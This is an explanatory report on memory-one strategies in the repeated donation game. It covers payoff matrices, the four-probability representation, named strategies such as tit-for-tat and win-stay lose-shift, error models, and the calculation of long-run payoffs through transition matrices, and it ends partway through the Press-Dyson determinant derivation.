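# Memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game: the four-probability representation, the payoff matrix and the normalisation b − c = 1

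## What is the repeated donation game?

The repeated donation game is a model from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two players meet repeatedly, and in each round both decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to pay a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b. Biologists, economists and mathematicians use the game to study direct reciprocity, cooperation in which people help those who have helped them. LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, call it the most basic model of reciprocity.

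### A single round

Neighbours who collect each other's children from school are one of the everyday cases of reciprocity in *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games*, and the game fits them well. Suppose that Ann and Ben have children at different schools. Ann is free on Tuesday afternoons and Ben on Thursday afternoons. On Sunday evening each decides, without consulting the other, whether to spend the coming free afternoon fetching the other's child. The trip costs the driver c. For the other parent, who would otherwise have to leave work early, it is worth b. Making the trip is cooperation (C) and staying at home is defection (D). Ann's payoff for the week depends on both decisions:

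| Ann's move | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b − c | −c |
| Defect | b | 0 |

If both make the trip, each gains b and loses c. If only Ann does, she loses c and Ben gains b. If neither does, neither gains or loses anything. Ben's payoffs come from the same table with the names swapped.

The four payoffs have standard letters. R (the reward) is what each player gets when both cooperate, and P (the punishment) is what each gets when both defect. If only one player cooperates, the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff) and the defector gets T (the temptation). In the donation game, R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. Later sections use b = 3 and c = 1 as a running example, which gives R = 2, S = −1, T = 3 and P = 0.

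The term "donation game" has two meanings. In work on direct reciprocity, it usually means the two-sided game described here. In research on reputation, according to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), it means a one-sided choice in which a donor either pays c to give a recipient b or does not, and the recipient does nothing. Two such choices made at the same time, one in each direction, produce the table above.

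If the game lasts only one week, Ann does better by defecting. If Ben is going to cooperate, she earns 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Ben is going to defect, she earns −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, which is the cost of the trip. The two differences are equal because of a special feature of donation payoffs. Ann's trip does not influence Ben's decision that week, so she controls only whether she incurs the cost c. Ben is in the same position. If both players reason this way, they both defect and earn 0, although both would prefer the 2 they would each earn from mutual cooperation.

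A best reply is a strategy that earns a player at least as much as any other strategy could against the other player's strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other. In a single round, a strategy is just a move. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* (Iyer and Killingback, 2016) gives mutual defection as the donation game's only Nash equilibrium. In any other pair of moves, at least one player is cooperating and could gain c by defecting instead.

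The mathematician John Nash introduced the equilibrium point in a two-page note, *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950). One combination of strategies "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first does as well as possible against the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium point is a combination that counters itself. Nash's *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) contains a numerical example in which one pair of moves pays each player 1, another pays each −1, and the two mixed outcomes pay one player 10 and the other −10. These are the payoffs of a donation game with b = 11 and c = 9, after subtracting 1 from each. Nash gave the pair of moves that pays −1 each as the solution, without comment.

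### The prisoner's dilemma

The donation game belongs to a larger family, the prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story about two suspects, each of whom does better by confessing whatever the other does, though both would do better if both kept silent. Any two-player game of this symmetric form is a prisoner's dilemma if

T > R > P > S.

T > R makes defection the better move against a cooperator, and P > S makes it the better move against a defector. R > P makes mutual cooperation better for both players than mutual defection. In the donation game, the full ordering is b > b − c > 0 > −c, which holds whenever b > c > 0. In the running example, it is 3 > 2 > 0 > −1. If c were 0, a player in that example would have no reason to stay at home. As c approaches b, the gain from cooperating shrinks towards zero. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff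 in social dilemmas*, points out that at c = b a donation only moves value from one player to the other.

Most work on repeated play adds a second condition:

2R > T + S.

The condition concerns players who take turns cooperating. If Ann cooperates alone in odd weeks and Ben cooperates alone in even weeks, each alternates between S and T and averages (T + S)/2 per week. The condition requires this average to be less than R, so that the pair does best when both cooperate every week. The donation game always meets it because T + S = b − c = R, so taking turns earns exactly half of what full cooperation earns. In the running example, each player averages 1 per week by taking turns and 2 under full cooperation.

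Not every prisoner's dilemma is like this. If T rises from 3 to 6 and the other three payoffs stay the same, the first chain of inequalities still holds, but taking turns now yields 2.5 a week, against 2 for cooperating every time. In such games, cooperating as much as possible does not earn the players the most, and in Nowak's simulations of evolving populations, players could end up alternating. Authors differ over whether the second condition is part of the definition of a prisoner's dilemma, but this does not matter for the donation game, which satisfies it.

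### Many rounds

Neighbours usually deal with each other for more than one week, and repetition changes the problem because Ben can respond next week to what Ann does this week. How much it changes depends on what the players know about when the game will end.

Suppose both players know the game will last exactly 100 rounds. No rounds follow round 100, so each player defects, as in the one-round game. In round 99 both can foresee this, and since nothing they do will change the last round, they defect there too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round, back to round 1. Two players who follow it earn 0 over the whole game, while 100 rounds of mutual cooperation would have earned them 200 each.

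People do not settle into constant defection when they play. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, at the Rand Corporation in California, saw this in early 1950 when they had two colleagues play a game of this kind 100 times in a row. Nash commented on a draft of the study. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), he doubted that anyone could reason backwards through a hundred moves, and he distinguished games of fixed length from games in which another round is always possible. Later experience supports his doubt, since people play long games of known length much as they play games of unknown length, except in the last few rounds.

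Theorists therefore usually remove the known last round, commonly in one of two ways. One is to let the game continue after each round with some probability δ, which gives an expected length of 1/(1 − δ) rounds. The prospect of future rounds can make defecting less profitable than cooperating. Suppose Ben plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. If Ann always cooperates, she earns 2 in every round, for an expected total of 2/(1 − δ). If she always defects, she earns 3 in the first round and 0 afterwards, for a total of 3. At δ = 0.9 the expected length is ten rounds, and cooperating earns 20 on average, compared with 3 for defecting. At δ = 0.2 cooperating earns only 2.5. The two totals are equal at δ = 1/3, and in general at δ = c/b, so the larger the cost c is relative to the benefit b, the more likely another round has to be for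 cooperating to earn more.

The other way is to let the game run forever and give all rounds the same weight. Nowak describes this as a standard assumption, and the theory of memory-one strategies mostly relies on it. Total payoffs can't be used to compare players here, since earning 2 a round and earning 1 a round both add up to infinity. A player's score is instead the average payoff per round, which is the limit, as n grows, of the player's total over the first n rounds divided by n. This average is 2 for two players who always cooperate and 1 for two who take turns cooperating.

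No real pair of neighbours will play infinitely many rounds. The assumption represents a relationship in which neither side ever has reason to think that the current meeting is the last. It also means that no finite stretch of play affects the long-run average. When tit-for-tat meets a player who always defects, it loses 1 in the first round and the defector gains 3, but both get 0 in every later round, so both average 0. The averages would still be 0 if the opening exploitation lasted a thousand rounds, so the version with δ is better for anyone who cares about early losses.

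### Strategies, and why there are too many

In a repeated game, a move is C or D in one round. A strategy is a complete plan that specifies a player's move after every possible history of play, including the empty history before the first round. The plan may also specify a probability instead of a definite move, such as cooperating with probability 0.3 after a certain history.

The number of such plans grows very quickly with the number of rounds. One round can end in four ways, so there are 4 possible histories before round 2, 16 before round 3 and 64 before round 4. A plan for a three-round game has to fix a move at 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 points, so there are 2^21 = 2,097,152 plans even if none of them use chance. An endless game has infinitely many possible histories, and therefore infinitely many strategies.

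Limiting players' memory can still leave a huge number of possible strategies. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) discusses an early computer simulation by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which players remembered three rounds and never randomised. Each strategy was a list of 70 moves, so there were 2 to the power 70 possible strategies, about a billion trillion. Axelrod's populations had 20 members and ran for at most 150 generations, so a single run could try at most 3,000 strategies.

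This abundance complicates the analysis of even a single strategy. A strategy is a best reply to itself if no other strategy earns more against it, and Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, note that showing this takes, in principle, uncountably many comparisons. There are also many equilibria. A family of results known as the folk theorem implies that, when the future matters enough, practically any division of the gains can arise in a Nash equilibrium, provided that both players get at least the payoff for mutual defection. In the running example, both players average 2 in some equilibria, 1 in others and 0 in others. The existence of a cooperative equilibrium is therefore weak evidence that anyone will cooperate.

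Researchers respond by allowing only a limited set of strategies. LaPorte and colleagues state the aim plainly: the set should be small enough to analyse systematically and still large enough to contain the interesting behaviour. The choice has consequences, though, because whether a strategy is an equilibrium depends on which alternatives the model admits. Three strategies are enough to see it. These are the long-run average payoffs, with b = 3 and c = 1, of the strategy on the left against each of the strategies along the top:

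| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Always defect | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If players can only always cooperate or always defect, the game reduces to the one-round dilemma, and constant defection is the only equilibrium. Adding tit-for-tat creates a second equilibrium, in which both players use tit-for-tat, because no strategy in the table earns more than 2 against it. If the only strategies are "always cooperate" and tit-for-tat, every payoff is 2, so neither player can gain by switching, and two unconditional cooperators are in equilibrium. They are no longer in equilibrium if constant defection is allowed, because it earns 3 against an unconditional cooperator. A claim that a strategy is stable must therefore specify the rival strategies considered or include a proof that adding more would not change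 the result.

Most theoretical work on reciprocity focuses on memory-one strategies, which depend only on the previous round and are described by four probabilities. Only 16 memory-one strategies never randomise, compared with 65,536 strategies that remember two rounds.

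## How do four probabilities describe a strategy?

A player who remembers only the last round needs four instructions, one for each way that round can have ended. A memory-one strategy supplies them as a list of probabilities,

p = (p1, p2, p3, p4),

where p1 is the probability of cooperating after CC, p2 after CD, p3 after DC and p4 after DD. The player's own move comes first in each pair. If Ann drove last week and Ben stayed at home, the outcome is CD for Ann, and she drives this week with probability p2.

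Suppose Ann's list is (0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1). After a week in which both parents drove, she drives again with probability 0.9. The probability is 0.2 if only she drove, 0.6 if only Ben drove, and 0.1 if neither did. The four numbers need not add up to 1, because each belongs to a different situation. Each can take any value from 0 to 1 whatever the others are, so the memory-one strategies are the points of a four-dimensional cube, [0, 1]^4. The list doesn't include the game's costs and benefits, so the same point describes the same behaviour in any repeated game with two moves.

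### The named strategies

Six kinds of strategy come up so often that they have names:

| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | x | 1 | x |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grim | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two ignore the past, so the four entries of each are equal. Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move, which is the second letter of the outcome, so its entry is 1 where that letter is C and 0 where it is D. Hence p3 = 1, meaning that a tit-for-tat player who has just defected against a cooperator goes back to cooperating.

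Generous tit-for-tat does the same but forgives a defection with some probability x between 0 and 1. To see how large x can safely be, suppose Ben plays this strategy and Ann considers staying at home for one week in which she would otherwise have driven. She saves c. The following week Ben drives with probability x instead of with certainty, so she loses b(1 − x) on average. She gains nothing by defecting as long as b(1 − x) is at least c, which means x is at most 1 − c/b. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) sets x equal to this limit. With b = 3 and c = 1 the limit is 2/3, so Ben can forgive two defections in three.

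The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the calculation to a 1985 paper by Molander and generalises it to any prisoner's dilemma, where x is the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P). For donation payoffs, both expressions equal 1 − c/b. For the payoffs in Axelrod's tournaments (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), they equal 1/3 and 1/2, so x should be 1/3, not the 25% given in the Encyclopedia.

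Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move after a good payoff (R or T) and changes it after a bad one (S or P). After CC the payoff is R, so the player stays with C and p1 = 1. After CD the payoff is S, so the player shifts to D and p2 = 0. After DC the payoff is T, so the player stays with D and p3 = 0. After DD the payoff is P, so the player shifts to C and p4 = 1. The player therefore cooperates exactly when both players made the same move last time. The strategy is also called Pavlov, and Rapoport and Chammah, who identified it early in the history of game theory, called it "simpleton".

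Grim cooperates until someone defects and then defects for ever. It needs to remember only the last round to do this. After Ben defects, Ann defects in the next round. Her own last move is then D, and since p3 and p4 are both 0, she defects in every later round too. Nash described Grim in the 1950s.

### From three numbers to four

Before the four-probability representation, Nowak and Sigmund (1988), in *Game Dynamical Aspects of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, described a strategy by three numbers, (y, p, q). A player opens with cooperation with probability y. In later rounds the player cooperates with probability p if the other player has just cooperated and with probability q if the other player has just defected. Tit-for-tat is (1, 1, 0). They used probabilities because real animals make mistakes, and cited experiments on sticklebacks and observations of tree swallows as evidence that an opponent's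 last move makes an animal more or less likely to cooperate but does not determine its response.

They kept the triple in *The evolution of stochastic strategies in the prisoner's dilemma* (1990), where they treated the sequence of random moves as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. Nowak's *Stochastic strategies in the prisoner's dilemma* (1990) analysed strategies that depend only on the opponent's previous move. The 1990 papers therefore code a strategy as a few conditional probabilities, but do not yet use the four-entry list. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nowak and Sigmund's 1992 simulations still used the older code.

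*A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993), also by Nowak and Sigmund, added the player's own last move. Win-stay, lose-shift cannot be described without it. After the other player cooperates, a win-stay, lose-shift player cooperates if the previous outcome was CC and defects if it was DC. The older code had a single probability p of cooperating after the other player cooperated, and p cannot be both 1 and 0, so no simulation restricted to that code could have found this strategy.

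### Corners, interior and subsets

The 16 memory-one strategies that never randomise have lists made up only of zeros and ones, and they are the corners of the cube. In the interior, every entry lies strictly between 0 and 1. A player who tosses a fair coin each week is at the centre, (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2). Generous tit-for-tat is on the boundary but not at a corner, because it cooperates with certainty after cooperation and randomises after a defection. If both players' lists lie in the interior, any outcome can follow any other, so play can't get stuck in one pattern.

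Reactive strategies, which the older code writes as a pair (p, q), form a square inside the cube. They satisfy p1 = p3 and p2 = p4, so the pair becomes the list (p, q, p, q). Four of the cube's 16 corners are reactive: always defect, always cooperate, tit-for-tat and the reverse of tit-for-tat, (0, 1, 0, 1), which cooperates only after the other player defects.

Counting strategies satisfy p2 = p3. A player who uses one responds only to the number of cooperators in the last round (two, one or none), and so is as likely to cooperate after being exploited as after exploiting the other player. LaPorte and colleagues list grim and win-stay lose-shift as counting strategies. These strategies have three free probabilities and include eight of the 16 corners.

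Unconditional strategies, with all four entries equal, form a line from always defect through the centre to always cooperate. They are the only strategies that are both reactive (p1 = p3 and p2 = p4) and counting (p2 = p3), because these conditions together make all four entries equal. Tit-for-tat belongs to the reactive family and win-stay lose-shift to the counting family.

Six corners are neither reactive nor counting. They include (1, 1, 0, 0), often called "repeat", whose player does the same thing every week, and (0, 0, 1, 1), whose player alternates. A third, (1, 0, 1, 1), defects only after cooperating with a defector. The Axelrod library, a collection of open-source programs for playing repeated games that Vincent Knight started in 2015, includes a probabilistic version of it, (1, 0, 1, 2/3), under the name Firm But Fair.

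### Whose move comes first?

Ann and Ben each write their own move first, so they label a week differently when only one of them drives. If Ann drives and Ben stays at home, the week is CD for Ann and DC for Ben. Ann looks up the second entry of her list p, while Ben looks up the third entry of his list q. The probability that both drive the following week is therefore p2 × q3. Listing the four outcomes from Ann's side puts Ben's entries in the order (q1, q3, q2, q4). Wang and Lin (2019), in *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games*, print a table of this correspondence to keep readers from mixing up the entries.

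Forgetting the swap can change the results. Suppose both parents play tit-for-tat and Ann has just driven alone. Ann's next move is D, because p2 = 0, and Ben's is C, because q3 = 1, so they keep taking turns. Without the swap, we would use q2 = 0 for Ben and wrongly conclude that both stay at home from then on. The error has no effect with win-stay lose-shift or grim, because both are counting strategies, for which q2 = q3. Tit-for-tat is therefore a good test case for a computer program, since it exposes an error that those two would miss.

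Some authors label the entries by payoff. In *Evolution of extortion in iterated prisoner's dilemma games*, Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013) write pR, pS, pT and pP for p1, p2, p3 and p4, the probabilities of cooperating after earning R, S, T and P. The subscript refers to the player's own payoff, so it is clear whose move comes first, but the order of the entries changes within the paper. The introduction puts S before T, while the definition of zero-determinant strategies, which force a linear relation between the players' payoffs, puts T before S. Tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0) in the first order and (1, 1, 0, 0) in the second, where a reader could easily mistake it for "repeat".

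A harder case to spot is Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They use the familiar labels p_cc, p_cd, p_dc and p_dd, but in their formulas player Y holds the strategy and the opponent X's move comes first. Tit-for-tat provides a check. It is the case χ = 1 and φ = 1/(B + C) of their formulas, where χ and φ are two adjustable numbers and B and C are the benefit and the cost. Substituting these values gives

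p_dc = 1 − (C + B)/(B + C) = 0 and p_cd = (B + C)/(B + C) = 1.

A tit-for-tat player defects after cooperating with a defector, so their p_dc must be the entry for that situation, which is p2 here. Their p_cd is p3. Anyone copying a list from their formulas into this report's notation has to swap the two middle entries.

### The first move

The four probabilities don't apply to the first round, because there is no previous round to respond to. A complete strategy therefore needs a fifth number, p0, the probability of cooperating in the first round. Wang and Lin state p0 separately from the other four, and the Axelrod library stores an initial move alongside each list of four probabilities.

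Whether p0 matters depends on the game and on the two lists. If two tit-for-tat players never make mistakes and both start by cooperating, they cooperate for ever and average 2 a round each in the running example. If one starts with C and the other with D, they take turns cooperating and average 1 each. If both start with D, neither ever cooperates and both get 0. The two lists are the same in all three cases, so the four probabilities alone do not determine the long-run payoffs. The start matters even more for "Repeat", which is the same as always cooperate when p0 = 1 and the same as always defect when p0 = 0.

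The first move eventually stops mattering when both lists lie in the interior of the cube, because chance erases any trace of it. Hilbe and colleagues write that it plays no role in the long run, but it does for two tit-for-tat players who never make mistakes. If both start with C, they average 2 each in the running example. Hilbe and colleagues give tit-for-tat a payoff of (b − c)/2 against itself, or 1 in the example, which is the average when players occasionally make mistakes.

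In a game that may stop after any round, the first move always counts toward the expected payoff. If the probability of another round is 0.2, the expected length is 1.25 rounds, and the first round makes up 80% of expected play.

Including the first move also changes the number of strategies that never randomise. Sixteen corners with two possible openings give 32 codes, but some codes describe the same strategy because they differ only in instructions that are never used. A player who starts with C and has p1 = p2 = 1 never defects, so p3 and p4 make no difference, and four codes all describe unconditional cooperation. Four codes that start with D likewise describe unconditional defection. Removing three duplicates from each group leaves the 26 strategies that the economist Bruce Linster used in simulations described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

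Other differences disappear only in the long run. Wang and Lin show that grim and always defect earn the same average payoff against any opponent whose four probabilities are all strictly between 0 and 1, because such an opponent eventually defects and grim never cooperates again afterwards. Against an opponent who always cooperates, grim behaves very differently from always defect because it keeps cooperating.

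### Mistakes

People sometimes do the opposite of what they intended. Ann may mean to collect Ben's child and get stuck in traffic. Suppose that a player's intended move turns into the other one with probability ε, independently in every round. A player with entry p1 then cooperates after CC in one of two ways: by intending to cooperate and succeeding, which has probability (1 − ε)p1, or by intending to defect and slipping, which has probability ε(1 − p1). The same holds for the other entries, so the whole list becomes

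p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

Baek and colleagues use this formula. At ε = 0.01, tit-for-tat becomes (0.99, 0.01, 0.99, 0.01), and a generous player's x of 2/3 becomes about 0.663. The cube shrinks towards its centre, so every entry lies between ε and 1 − ε. At ε = 1/2, every strategy becomes the coin-tosser. For any smaller positive ε, every list lies in the cube's interior, so the first move is irrelevant in the long run.

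The result is again a list of four probabilities, so execution errors need no new notation. But these probabilities don't show what a player intends. As Nowak and Sigmund pointed out, a player who cooperates with probability 0.95 after cooperation may be randomising on purpose, or may intend to cooperate every time and fail in one case out of 20. The other player can't tell which from the moves alone.

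Small errors separate strategies that look alike when nothing goes wrong. Suppose that Ann and Ben use the same strategy and have been cooperating, and that Ben then stays at home by mistake. If no further mistakes occur, the outcomes from Ann's side are:

| Both play | Week of the mistake | One week later | Two weeks later | Three weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | CD | DC | CD | DC |
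| Win-stay lose-shift | CD | DD | CC | CC |
| Grim | CD | DD | DD | DD |

Two generous tit-for-tat players with x = 2/3 return to mutual cooperation with probability 2/3 in each week after the mistake. Grim and win-stay lose-shift differ only in p4, which determines whether two players using the same strategy recover from a mistake. When errors are rare, two win-stay lose-shift players cooperate almost all the time, so Baek and colleagues call the strategy a self-cooperator. They call grim a self-defector because two grim players almost never cooperate under the same conditions.

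Errors also show what p3 does. If a win-stay, lose-shift player accidentally defects against someone who always cooperates, the player earns T and keeps defecting, because p3 = 0. A tit-for-tat player in the same position goes back to cooperating, because p3 = 1. In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, Nowak and Sigmund say that win-stay, lose-shift has two advantages over tit-for-tat: it corrects mistakes and exploits unconditional cooperators.

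Misreading the other player's move needs a different formula from misexecuting one's own. If Ann does what she intends but mistakes Ben's last move for its opposite with probability ε, then after CC she uses p2 instead of p1 with that probability, so her effective first entry is (1 − ε)p1 + εp2. Misreading doesn't affect how an unconditional cooperator plays, but execution errors do. Four probabilities still describe a strategy under either kind of error. Grim, for example, becomes (1 − ε, ε, 0, 0) when the player misreads moves and (1 − ε, ε, ε, ε) when the player misexecutes their own.

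Four probabilities are no longer enough if players respond to their own intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a model by Sugden in which players know when they have defected by accident and can atone by cooperating more in later rounds. A memory-one strategy can't represent such a player because it has only one probability for the outcome DC, whether the defection was accidental or deliberate.

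### A strategy that does not fit

Tit-for-two-tats defects only if the other player has defected twice in a row. It is barely more complicated than tit-for-tat, but no choice of four probabilities reproduces it. To see why, let Ann play it and compare two possible histories:

| | Two weeks ago | Last week | Ann's move now |
|---|---|---|---|
| First history | CC | CD | C |
| Second history | CD | CD | D |

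Ann cooperated throughout both histories because Ben had not yet defected twice in a row. Last week's outcome was CD in both. A memory-one player cooperates with the same probability p2 after that outcome in either history, but playing tit-for-two-tats would require p2 = 1 in the first and p2 = 0 in the second.

An intermediate value such as p2 = 1/2 does not solve the problem, because Ann would then retaliate against half of all isolated defections and overlook half of all second defections in a row, and tit-for-two-tats never does either. Generous tit-for-tat is limited in the same way. It can match an average level of forgiveness, but it cannot make forgiveness depend on whether a defection is the first or the second. Ann has to remember Ben's last two moves to follow tit-for-two-tats exactly.

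## How are the long-run payoffs of two strategies calculated?

The two players' lists of four probabilities determine how likely each outcome of a round is to follow each outcome of the previous round. These likelihoods determine the long-run shares of rounds that end in CC, CD, DC and DD. A player's long-run payoff is the average of R, S, T and P, weighted by those shares, so it can be calculated without simulating the game.

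### From one round to the next

Let Ann use the list p and Ben the list q, and suppose that both drove last week. Ann drives again with probability p1 and Ben with probability q1. They decide independently, so both drive with probability p1q1, only Ann with probability p1(1 − q1), only Ben with probability (1 − p1)q1, and neither with probability (1 − p1)(1 − q1). These four numbers add up to 1 and form the first row of the transition matrix M. The other three outcomes of last week supply the other rows:

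| Last round | CC next | CD next | DC next | DD next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | p1q1 | p1(1 − q1) | (1 − p1)q1 | (1 − p1)(1 − q1) |
| CD | p2q3 | p2(1 − q3) | (1 − p2)q3 | (1 − p2)(1 − q3) |
| DC | p3q2 | p3(1 − q2) | (1 − p3)q2 | (1 − p3)(1 − q2) |
| DD | p4q4 | p4(1 − q4) | (1 − p4)q4 | (1 − p4)(1 − q4) |

Ben's q3 is in the second row and his q2 is in the third because a week that is CD for Ann is DC for Ben.

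Suppose Ann's list is (0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1) and Ben plays tit-for-tat, (1, 0, 1, 0). Then M is:

| Last round | CC next | CD next | DC next | DD next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| CD | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| DC | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| DD | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

Half the entries are 0 because Ben's next move is never in doubt.

### The stationary distribution

Write the probabilities of the four outcomes in some week as a row of four numbers. Multiplying this row by M gives the probabilities for the following week. A stationary distribution v = (v_CC, v_CD, v_DC, v_DD) is a row that the multiplication leaves unchanged:

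vM = v, with v_CC + v_CD + v_DC + v_DD = 1.

Written out, vM = v is four equations, one for each outcome. The first is

v_CC = p1q1 v_CC + p2q3 v_CD + p3q2 v_DC + p4q4 v_DD.

The right-hand side is the total probability of arriving at CC, which must equal the share of CC. Any three of the four equations imply the fourth, so determining the shares also requires the condition that they add up to 1.

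For Ann and Ben, the first equation is v_CC = 0.9v_CC + 0.2v_CD, so v_CC is twice v_CD. The third is v_DC = 0.1v_CC + 0.8v_CD, so v_DC equals v_CD. The fourth is v_DD = 0.4v_DC + 0.9v_DD, so v_DD is four times v_DC. The shares are therefore in the proportion 2 : 1 : 1 : 4, and v = (1/4, 1/8, 1/8, 1/2). The last share, v_DD = 1/2, is the long-run fraction of weeks in which neither parent drives.

Akin (2013), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, explains why these are long-run shares. The average of the weekly probabilities over the first n weeks always converges to a stationary distribution as n grows, even if the weekly probabilities themselves do not converge. For example, two tit-for-tat players who take turns cooperating alternate between CD and DC for ever. If M has only one stationary distribution, the average converges to it whatever happened in the first week.

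The payoffs enter only now:

π1 = v · (R, S, T, P) = v_CC R + v_CD S + v_DC T + v_DD P,

π2 = v · (R, T, S, P) = v_CC R + v_CD T + v_DC S + v_DD P.

Player 2 earns T when player 1 earns S, and S when player 1 earns T. With b = 3 and c = 1, Ann averages 2/4 − 1/8 + 3/8 = 0.75 a week, and so does Ben. Akin notes that π2 − π1 equals (v_CD − v_DC)(T − S), so two players earn the same exactly when CD and DC are equally common.

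The lists specify how players respond to moves, so M contains no payoffs and v does not depend on them. A player may choose a list with the payoffs in mind, as when the limit on generous tit-for-tat's forgiveness is 1 − c/b, but once both lists are fixed, changing the costs or benefits does not affect who drives when.

One calculation of v can therefore be used for every game with two moves. Nowak uses this to compare two strategies against a random opponent, whose four probabilities are each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The first strategy, (1/2, 0, 1, 1/2), changes its move after any round in which only one player cooperated. Its average shares are about 0.246 each for CC and DD and 0.254 each for CD and DC. The second, (1/2, 1, 0, 1/2), keeps its move after such rounds, and its average shares are about 0.206 each for CC and DD and 0.294 each for CD and DC. With b = 3 and c = 1, both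 strategies earn 1 on average. If T rises to 6, the shares stay the same, but the first strategy earns 1.76 and the second 1.88.

### One mistake, two strategies

Suppose now that Ann and Ben both play win-stay lose-shift and that each carries out the opposite of the intended move with probability ε = 0.01. The effective list is (0.99, 0.01, 0.01, 0.99) for both. The rows of M for CC and DD are the same, and so are the rows for CD and DC:

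| Last round | CC next | CD next | DC next | DD next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC or DD | 0.9801 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| CD or DC | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.9801 |

Whatever happened last week, CD follows with probability ε(1 − ε) = 0.0099, because exactly one player, Ben or Ann depending on the intended move, has to slip. The same is true of DC, so v_CD = v_DC = 0.0099. That leaves 0.9802 for CC and DD together. CC follows either of these with probability 0.9801 and follows CD or DC with probability 0.0001, so

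v_CC = 0.9801 × 0.9802 + 0.0001 × 0.0198 ≈ 0.9607,

and v_DD ≈ 0.0195. Ann's cooperation rate is γ = v_CC + v_CD ≈ 0.9706. Her payoff with b = 3 and c = 1 is about 1.94, compared with 2 if nobody ever slipped.

For two tit-for-tat players with the same error rate, the effective list is (0.99, 0.01, 0.99, 0.01):

| Last round | CC next | CD next | DC next | DD next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.9801 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
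| CD | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.0099 |
| DC | 0.0099 | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| DD | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.9801 |

Here every column of M adds up to 1, as every row does, so the solution of vM = v is v = (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4). The cooperation rate is 1/2 and the payoff is 1. When players make a mistake once in a hundred moves, win-stay lose-shift players lose about 3% of what they could earn, and tit-for-tat players lose half.

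The difference comes from how long a mistake's effects last. During a cooperative stretch, one mistake makes two win-stay lose-shift players miss three trips. One is the trip missed by mistake, and the other two are both trips the week after. The players make about 2ε mistakes a week between them, so they miss about 6ε of the two trips they could make each week. The cooperation rate is therefore about 1 − 3ε, or 0.97.

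When two tit-for-tat players are both cooperating or both defecting, a mistake by one makes them start taking turns driving, and only another mistake can end this. At least one player makes a mistake in about 2% of weeks, so the turn-taking lasts about 50 weeks on average. The two parents are equally likely to make the mistake that ends it. If the parent who meant to stay at home drives, both drive and mutual cooperation returns. If the parent who meant to drive stays at home, both stay at home until another mistake restarts the turn-taking. In the long run, the players spend half their time taking turns, a quarter both cooperating and a quarter both defecting.

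Making mistakes rarer lengthens all these spells by the same factor, so their proportions don't change. At ε = 0.0001 a spell lasts about 5,000 weeks, and the cooperation rate is still 1/2. Tit-for-tat is therefore neither a self-cooperator nor a self-defector in Baek and colleagues' terms. Grim, a self-defector, has v_CC = ε/2 against itself, so at ε = 0.01 its cooperation rate is about 0.015.

Baek and colleagues set b = 1 and add c to every payoff to avoid negative numbers, so they give two noisy tit-for-tat players a payoff of (1 + c)/2. Subtracting c leaves (1 − c)/2, which is half the payoff for mutual cooperation and agrees with the result above.

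### The determinant formula

Solving vM = v for each pair of lists is easy with numbers but tedious with symbols. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found a formula that uses determinants to give the payoffs without first finding v. The determinant of a square table of numbers is a number computed from its entries, and it is zero when one row is a combination of the others.

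The derivation starts by rewriting vM = v as v(M − I) = 0, where I is the identity matrix. The rows of M − I, weighted by v, sum to zero, so its determinant is zero. The adjugate of M − I is a matrix whose entries are the determinants of the 3 × 3 submatrices of M − I, with alternating signs. Multiplying the adjugate by M − I gives the determinant times I, which is zero here. Each row of the adjugate therefore satisfies the same equation as v, and when the stationary distribution is unique, each row must be a multiple of v.

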